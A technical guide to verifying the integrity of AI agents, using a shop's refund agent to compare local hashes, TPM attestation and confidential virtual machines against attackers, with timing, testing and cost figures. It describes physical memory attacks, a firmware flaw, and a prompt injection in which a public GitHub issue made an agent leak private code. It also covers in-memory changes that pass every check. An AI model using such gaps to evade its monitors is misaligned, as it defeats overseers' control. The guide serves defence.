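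In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Intel said in response to two earlier attacks that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also consider DDRop out of scope, and that no simple software patch can fix it.

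The boundary between attacks that are in and out of scope is less clear than these replies suggest. An Intel article by Kodalapura lists protection against "simple" physical attacks, such as probing memory or swapping memory modules, among TDX's objectives. Whether an attack is simple depends partly on the equipment, and using a $159 device that someone can fit in minutes is close to simple. AMD sometimes releases mitigations for attacks it considers out of scope, as it did for the flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which requires physical access.

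Reassurance about newer hardware can also become outdated quickly. On 22 October 2025, test equipment maker Keysight (2025) noted that two attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory didn't directly apply to DDR5 or Intel TDX. This was correct about those two attacks, but six days later TEE.fail became public, an attack that affects both DDR5 and TDX.

For an operator that owns its machines, how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on who needs the evidence. If the operator only wants to detect intruders who come in over the network, it loses little, because it can lock the server room, record visits and inspect the memory slots after any unexplained downtime.

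The shop's evidence is much less convincing to a payment company that doesn't trust the shop and wants proof that the agent is unaltered, because the shop is a possible attacker with unlimited time alone with the server. The same problem affects NVIDIA's design for running one firm's secret model on another firm's hardware. In these cases, the excluded attacker is the party that the evidence is supposed to constrain, so the other side needs contracts, independent inspections or a host that neither side controls.

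A cloud customer also has to trust the provider's physical security. The provider's technicians are possible attackers, but a reputable provider has a strong incentive to control access to its buildings and can't easily hide a device from its own auditors. Confidential computing still makes spying harder for the provider's ordinary administrators if the firmware is current.

### TPMs and the firmware that feeds them

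Fabricked, TEE.fail and DDRop target confidential virtual machines, not TPMs. A physical TPM keeps its keys and registers outside the server's main memory, so reading that memory doesn't reveal them. A virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine is more exposed, because an attacker who can change the machine's memory may also be able to change the TPM's registers.

TPMs have flaws of their own. In 2025, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed CVE-2025-2884, an error in its TPM 2.0 reference code. An attacker who can already send commands to an affected TPM might be able to read some of its internal data or crash it. Fixing it requires a firmware update from the manufacturer.

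A more serious recent flaw is in the firmware that sets up the TPM. A later edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes CVE-2026-97631, which has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10 and affects EDK II, the open-source code that nearly every firmware vendor builds on. An attacker who knows the exact firmware version and can send traffic to a server while it boots over the network can run code before secure boot takes effect.

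This could defeat measured boot even if the TPM works perfectly. The stored firmware is unaltered, so PCR 0 would hold the approved value. The attacker's code could then send the TPM false measurements of whatever loads next. The shop should switch off network boot if it doesn't need it. Once the manufacturer supplies corrected firmware, the shop should install it and remove the old version's measurements from the approved list.

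### Reproducible builds and public logs

Even a perfect measurement only identifies software. If an intruder tampers with the shop's build machine, the release engineer may approve the hash of a malicious disk image, and attestation will then confirm that all ten servers are running it. Bratus and colleagues point out that a system's trusted part is called "trusted" because users have no choice but to trust it, not because it is trustworthy.

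A *reproducible build* lets other people check where a hash came from. Anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools and settings should get the same file, byte for byte:

H(build(source code, tools, settings)) = reference value

Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. They may include the current time, the name of the engineer's folder, or files in whatever order the disk returned them. Once the engineer fixes these details and records the exact version of every tool, a colleague can repeat the build on a separate machine. An intruder would then have to tamper with both machines in the same way to avoid a mismatch. A compiler with a hidden backdoor could still compromise both builds without causing a mismatch if both people used it.

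Reproducibility connects the hash to source code, but somebody still has to read that code. Reproducibility also doesn't work well for models, because training is too expensive to repeat for a check and rarely produces identical weights. Nobody can review 70 billion weights by reading them, so the best a reviewer can do is test the model and record the hash of the exact version tested.

A *transparency log* deals with secret releases. It is a public list that a publisher can add to but can't edit without others noticing. The log's operator combines the entries into a tree of hashes and signs the root. With four releases, a to d,

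root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that release c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a ‖ b), and the verifier recomputes the root. For a log with a million entries, this proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

The verifier can then refuse any measurement that isn't in the log. A publisher could still release a malicious version, but couldn't give it to one customer without leaving a public record. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. A phone sends data only to servers whose software is in a public log.

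A dishonest log operator could show different lists to different people, so independent organisations should compare the signed roots. Someone also has to read the entries. If an intruder steals the shop's release key and publishes an altered refund agent, the log will help only if the shop notices a release that its engineers didn't make.

### Approved agents and hostile inputs

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its components:

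output = f(components, input, chance)

Attestation covers only an agent's components. The agent's behavior also depends on its input, which includes customers' messages, web pages and the results of tool calls, and on chance, because many models choose their words partly at random.

Hackaday describes how the security company Noma Labs used prompt injection to make a GitHub agent reveal an organisation's private code. The researchers only had to post an issue in one of the organisation's public repositories. They didn't need to alter the agent's model, prompt or code, so a check of those components would have passed before, during and after the attack.

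Identity still gives some evidence of how the agent will behave, because test results for the same components apply to the deployed agent. Suppose the shop tests one combination of model, prompt and tools on 2,000 hostile refund requests and 10 succeed. If the server's measurements match that combination, about 0.5% is a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for similar requests. At 100 such requests a day, the shop would pay a fraudulent refund about every two days, even though the agent passed every integrity check. Attackers will also look for requests unlike those tested, and the failure rate for these could be far higher.

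Sardar and colleagues warn against treating attestation as proof that an agent is under effective control. A relying party also has to know what the agent may do, who is responsible for it and whether anyone can stop it. For the refund agent, a spending limit that the payment service enforces would reduce the damage from a successful prompt injection, regardless of the attestation result.

### Whether a software-only check would have done better

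| Failure | Would a software-only check have done better? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes memory after loading | Sometimes, against an attacker without administrator rights |
| Evidence comes from another machine | No. Without a protected key, the attacker can write a false report and has no need to relay a real one |
| The hypervisor or firmware is malicious | No. The attacker can alter everything that a software check depends on |
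| Someone installs a device on the memory hardware | No. An attacker with that much control could defeat a software check without the device |
| The approved software is harmful | No. The hashes would match in both cases, and reproducible builds and public logs help both kinds of check |
| A hostile input misleads the agent | No. Neither kind of check covers inputs |

The exception in the first row is a good reason to keep running the software check on a server that has a TPM. A pass adds little to the TPM's evidence, but a mismatch in a function's hash could reveal a change in memory that no TPM quote would show.

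## Choosing a level of assurance and testing the result

How much protection the refund agent needs depends on who might attack it and how much damage they could do before someone stopped them. Hashes may be enough if the shop is mainly worried about botched deployments. If it has to convince a payment company that its own administrators haven't tampered with the agent, it needs hardware evidence, and perhaps a host that neither company controls.

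### Four arrangements against five attackers

Most designs resemble one of four arrangements:

- *Local hashes.* A program on the agent's server compares files and functions with a manifest on the same server.
- *Signed manifest with a remote verifier.* The server computes the hashes, and another machine compares them with a manifest that the release engineer signed.
- *TPM attestation with file measurement.* A TPM signs a record of the boot software and the agent's files, and a remote verifier checks it.
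- *Confidential virtual machine with gated keys.* The processor isolates the machine and attests to it, the machine measures the agent's files, and a key service lets it sign refunds only after a valid report.

In the table, "detects" means a correctly configured check fails, "prevents" means the attack itself fails or the altered agent can't sign refunds, and "misses" means the check can still pass.

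| Attacker's position | Local hashes | Signed manifest, remote verifier | TPM with file measurement | Confidential machine, gated keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change stored files | Detects, unless the manifest or checker is writable | Detects, unless the checker is writable | Detects when the file loads | Prevents |
| Runs code in the agent's process | Detects some replaced functions | Detects some replaced functions | Detects unapproved library files; misses changes in memory | Prevents use of unapproved library files; misses changes in memory |
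| Has administrator rights | Misses | Misses | Detects altered files that the policy covers; misses changes in memory | Prevents use of altered files that the policy covers; misses changes in memory |
| Controls the firmware or hypervisor | Misses | Misses | Detects altered firmware if the first code to run is sound; misses a hostile hypervisor if the provider runs the TPM | Prevents known attacks if the processor's firmware is current |
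| Has physical access | Misses | Misses | Detects an altered disk; misses tampering with a separate TPM's wiring | Misses devices fitted to the memory hardware |

A remote verifier adds little protection against an administrator, because the server still controls what gets hashed. An organization that trusts its cloud provider but not everyone with an administrator's password gains most from a TPM with file measurement. A confidential virtual machine mainly adds protection from the provider. Gated keys are useful with either option, since a key service can also check TPM quotes.

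### When hashes are enough

Hashing alone is reasonable if the shop can undo anything the agent does, trusts everyone with administrator rights, and runs the agent under an account that can't change the manifest or the checker. An agent that drafts replies for staff to send and a test server with no access to real payments would both qualify.

Vendors use "high-assurance" loosely. The term should apply when the operator or an administrator is a possible attacker, or when the harm cannot be undone. The first condition also covers anyone who might steal an administrator's password, and the agent itself if it runs with administrator rights. For the second, the shop can cancel a $40 store credit, but it probably can't recover a transfer to a bank account that a thief has already emptied.

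Only some of the refund agent's actions meet this definition. Looking up an order needs little protection, but a refund above $100 needs much more. The policy code is supposed to hold these refunds for staff, and an attacker might start by removing that limit. The payment service can therefore require stronger evidence for large refunds than for small ones.

### How long an altered agent can keep paying

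With regular polling, the longest time that an altered agent can keep working is

longest exposure = time between requests + time to judge + time to act

Suppose the verifier requests evidence every 30 seconds and takes 2 seconds to obtain and judge it, and the payment service takes another 5 seconds to block the server. All numbers in this example are illustrative. In the worst case, an altered refund tool loads just after the server has produced its evidence, and the compromise lasts 30 + 2 + 5 = 37 seconds. At 20 actions a minute, the agent could take about 12 actions in that time. On average, the change would happen halfway between two requests, so the compromise would last 22 seconds and the agent could take about 7 actions.

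| Time between requests | Longest exposure | Actions at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17 seconds | About 6 |
| 30 seconds | 37 seconds | About 12 |
| 1 minute | 67 seconds | About 22 |
| 5 minutes | 307 seconds | About 102 |

Polling more often can't bring the exposure below 7 seconds, so at some point making the payment service react faster is better. The hardware may also be slower than the example assumes. Gedela and Yaswanth report about 3 seconds for a repeat check, which would raise the total to 38 seconds. If the verifier allows one missed reply, an intruder who blocks that reply gains another 30 seconds.

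Suppose the payment service also requires fresh evidence before any refund above $100. The altered tool has to load before it can send a refund, so its hash is already in the record when the payment service requests evidence. With polling alone, 12 refunds of $5,000 would cost the shop $60,000. The extra check would block all 12 and limit the intruder to at most 12 refunds of $100, or $1,200. Each large refund would take about 2 seconds longer.

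Both figures hold only if the compromise shows in the measurements. If an intruder changes only the memory of the running agent, every check passes until the server restarts. With a daily restart, the intruder could perform 28,800 actions. An hourly spending cap in the payment service also limits the loss in this case. With a cap of $2,000 an hour, the intruder could take $48,000 in a day, but an alert whenever the agent reached the cap would probably end the theft much sooner.

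*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar problem with old permissions. In its scenario, an organisation gives a scheduling component broad access to its customer-support agent at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on the authorisation it stored earlier, which lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. For the refund agent, that proof should include current measurements as well as a signature.

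### Acceptance tests

Before relying on any of these arrangements, the shop should make each of the following changes on a copy of the server connected to a test payment account.

| Test | Local hashes | Signed manifest, remote verifier | TPM with file measurement | Confidential machine, gated keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered policy file | Mismatch, and the agent doesn't start | Verifier rejects the server | Verifier rejects the server once the file loads | No signing permission at the next renewal |
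| Replaced function in memory | Mismatch, if the check runs in the agent's process | Mismatch, if the check runs in the agent's process | Pass, a known gap | Pass, a known gap |
| Swapped model | Mismatch, if the manifest covers the weights | Mismatch, if the manifest covers the weights | Verifier rejects the server | No signing permission at the next renewal |
| Replayed evidence | Doesn't apply | Verifier rejects the old nonce | Verifier rejects the old nonce | Key service rejects the old nonce |
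| Evidence from another machine | Doesn't apply | Verifier rejects it, unless someone copied the right server's key | Verifier rejects the unfamiliar attestation key | Key service rejects it, or the sender can't decrypt the reply |
| Unreachable verifier | No effect | Refunds stop when the last verdict expires | Refunds stop when the last verdict expires | Refunds stop when the signing permission expires |
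| Routine update | Pass with the new release's manifest | Pass, if the engineer signed the new manifest first | Pass, if the engineer approved the new hashes first | Server gets its keys, if the engineer approved the new measurements first |

The swapped-model test works only if the shop runs the model itself. With a hosted model, the shop can test only whether the agent detects a changed model name or version.

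The tester should judge each result by requesting a small refund and checking whether the payment service pays it. A warning on a dashboard shows that the verifier detected the change, but the refund may still go through.

Timing the tests also replaces the assumptions behind the 37 seconds with measurements. In Gedela and Yaswanth's trial, the verifier rejected a replayed report in 0.1 seconds but took about 15 seconds to reject a swapped program, an edited log or a software imitation of a TPM. Their verifier rejects TPMs without a manufacturer's certificate only when a strict setting is on, so the shop should test with the settings it will use in production.

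In two of the tests, an altered server is expected to pass. These tests confirm where the gap is and let the shop check that something else limits the damage. For example, after replacing the function that enforces the $100 limit, the tester can request a $5,000 refund and confirm that the payment service holds it for staff.

The shop also needs to know how often the check rejects a healthy server. Ten servers polled every 30 seconds produce 28,800 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 failed by mistake, the shop would lose a server about three times a day, and its engineers would soon be tempted to ignore the alarm. Polling intact servers for a week before enforcement begins should reveal a problem of this size. That week should include an operating-system update, since updates are a common cause of false alarms. Once every server runs the new release, the shop should also confirm that the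 check rejects a server running the old one.

When the verifier is unreachable, the agent can keep answering questions and looking up orders while refunds wait for staff. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes US guidance from October 2026 that calls for a shutdown policy covering monitor outages and tampering. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work. They should also preserve as much of the model and its environment as an investigation requires. For the refund agent, that means copying the server's memory and disk before restarting from a clean image, because a restart would erase any change that existed only in memory.

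### Signs of a hollow deployment

A system can produce genuine hardware signatures and still protect very little. These are the most telling signs:

- *The reference values came from the machine under test.* Someone approved whatever was running that day, or regenerates the list after each mismatch.
- *The verifier doesn't send a nonce.* Yesterday's good report will pass today.
- *Nobody acts on the results.* The verifier records a failure, and the payment service keeps paying.
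- *The verifier or key service runs on the agent's server.* An administrator there can change the verdict.
- *The approved list covers only the boot software.* The refund tool could be anything.
- *Several agents share one key.* A program that never passed attestation can use it too.
- *The check has never failed, even in a drill.* It may not be comparing anything.

Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% give each agent its own identity. They also point out that anyone can copy a model's weights and run many instances at once, so a verifier can't establish that an instance is unique unless hardware ties its identity to one machine.

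Copying sample code can also produce a system that passes attestation but isn't secure. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for the US standards agency NIST, explains how to release an AI model's key only to an attested confidential virtual machine. To keep the demonstration simple, its instructions store passwords in an unencrypted file, switch off the check on the key service's certificate, and allow the key service to run on the same virtual machine as the model. The draft warns against storing passwords this way in a secure system. An engineer who copied all three settings into production would still get valid reports from Intel's hardware, but the machine's administrator could alter the key service.

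An auditor can find most of these problems by asking who produced the reference values and on which machine, when the check last failed, and what happened to the agent's refunds when it did.

### Official guidance in late 2026

Official guidance mostly covers hardware roots of trust and AI agents separately, and its firmest rules concern the hardware. In guidance on TPMs, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2024) noted that the Department of Defense now requires them in many of its devices. According to ExecutiveGov, the requirement comes from DoD Instruction 8500.01 and the department's technical security guides. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Cybersecurity Guidance Recommends TPM Requirements for Government NSS* reports that, in separate guidance, the agency recommended that other government departments also require TPMs when they buy computers for national security systems, and stressed automated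 acceptance tests.

A rule that a computer must contain a TPM doesn't require anyone to use it to attest an agent. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases TPM guidance* lists start-up integrity checks among the uses that the 2024 guidance covers, but describes continuous integrity monitoring as a suggestion for the future. These rules apply to a private online shop only if it sells to the government on those terms.

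The six agencies' guidance comes closest to a requirement for agents, but it only recommends measures. These are cryptographic attestation in which agents prove that they run "expected and unmodified code", integrity checks on the agent's task definitions, and an approved list of tools and versions. The guidance does not specify a TPM or any other hardware root of trust. A report signed by ordinary software on the agent's server would arguably satisfy the wording, even though an administrator could forge it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still directing organisations to the guidance in July.

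The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. An agent that pays large refunds without human approval would go against their advice, however well the shop attests it.

NIST's work on agents is unfinished. Bartock and colleagues' draft, open for comment until 13 July 2026, offers one possible design, which is optional. Its key-release policies can require an approved version of the model, current firmware and verified hardware. The key service and the key storage system apply separate policies, so a mistake in one doesn't necessarily release the key.

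NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume on agents last of five, and NIST plans to finalise the series in 2027. NIST has renamed the series *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which explains that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

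On 27 October, NIST staff and a MITRE co-author published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that the principles include temporary, revocable access and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

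The October incident practices are voluntary too. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though companies that deploy agents can also use them. They define a "control incident" as an agent departing from its instructions without an attacker directing it. If an intruder altered the refund tool, that would therefore normally count as an ordinary security incident.

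Since no finished standard covers this, a company that wants evidence about another company's agent should specify in the contract which components to measure, which hardware signs the evidence, the maximum age of a verdict and what happens after a failure.

### What it costs

An organization that owns recent servers may not need to buy extra hardware, because most business computers already contain a TPM. Open-source verifiers such as Keylime are free. The main expense is paying engineers to approve new measurements, investigate false alarms and repeat the tests.

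A rough calculation shows when that time is well spent. Attestation pays for itself financially if the loss from a compromise would exceed

yearly cost ÷ (yearly chance of compromise × share of compromises that attestation stops)

Suppose attestation takes 4 hours of work a week at $80 an hour, or $16,640 a year. If the chance of a serious compromise is 1 in 100 a year and attestation would prevent half of such compromises, it breaks even when the loss from each one is about $3.3 million. An uncapped agent paying 20 refunds of $5,000 a minute could lose that much in about 33 minutes, assuming the account held enough money. With a cap of $2,000 an hour, it would take more than two months.

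The shop should therefore set the cap first. With the cap in place, TPM attestation is hard to justify on refund losses alone, unless the same engineers can cover many agents for little extra work. It becomes worthwhile when a payment company requires evidence, or when the agent could do harm that a spending cap doesn't limit, such as leaking customers' records.

### Older machines

Older machines can't always support these arrangements. Trzupek's slides, *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, describe an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic AI model. The hospital may have installed it years ago and can't take it offline, and the US regulator cleared it in a fixed configuration. The scanner may have a TPM but no confidential-computing features, or no TPM at all. Trzupek is an executive at DigiCert, which sells attestation services, so he has an interest in showing that such machines can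 be brought up to date.

For a machine with a TPM, he proposes recording approved boot measurements, signing and encrypting the model, and releasing the decryption key only after a remote verifier accepts a quote. The general approach is sound, but he suggests capturing the approved measurements once, while the device is in a "known-good state". After years of use, nobody can be sure a machine is in that state. The operator should get the measurements from the manufacturer, or measure a new unit with the same firmware and settings.

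For devices without a TPM, Trzupek falls back on the certificate that some manufacturers install in each device at the factory. He acknowledges that this method proves only the state of the device's files. Like other software-based checks, it offers little protection from an administrator. He also mentions software TPMs as an interim option, but a software TPM running on the device has the same weakness.

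An old server that runs the refund agent has better options than a scanner. Some servers have a socket for an add-on TPM, which helps if the firmware can send it measurements. Otherwise, the shop can leave the agent where it is and move payment authority to a newer, attested machine. The old server would only propose refunds, and the newer one would check each proposal against the order and the $100 limit before signing it. An intruder on the old server could still propose false refunds, but couldn't change the rules for approving them.

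Trzupek's most useful advice is to block the model only at start-up and when it requests its key, repeat the check between procedures, and define a safe reduced mode in advance. Shutting down a scanner mid-procedure because a check fails could endanger the patient. The same approach suits any agent whose sudden stop could do harm, such as one that controls heating or dispatches repair crews. The drawback is that if a procedure lasts 45 minutes, an altered model could run for at least that long before the next check.
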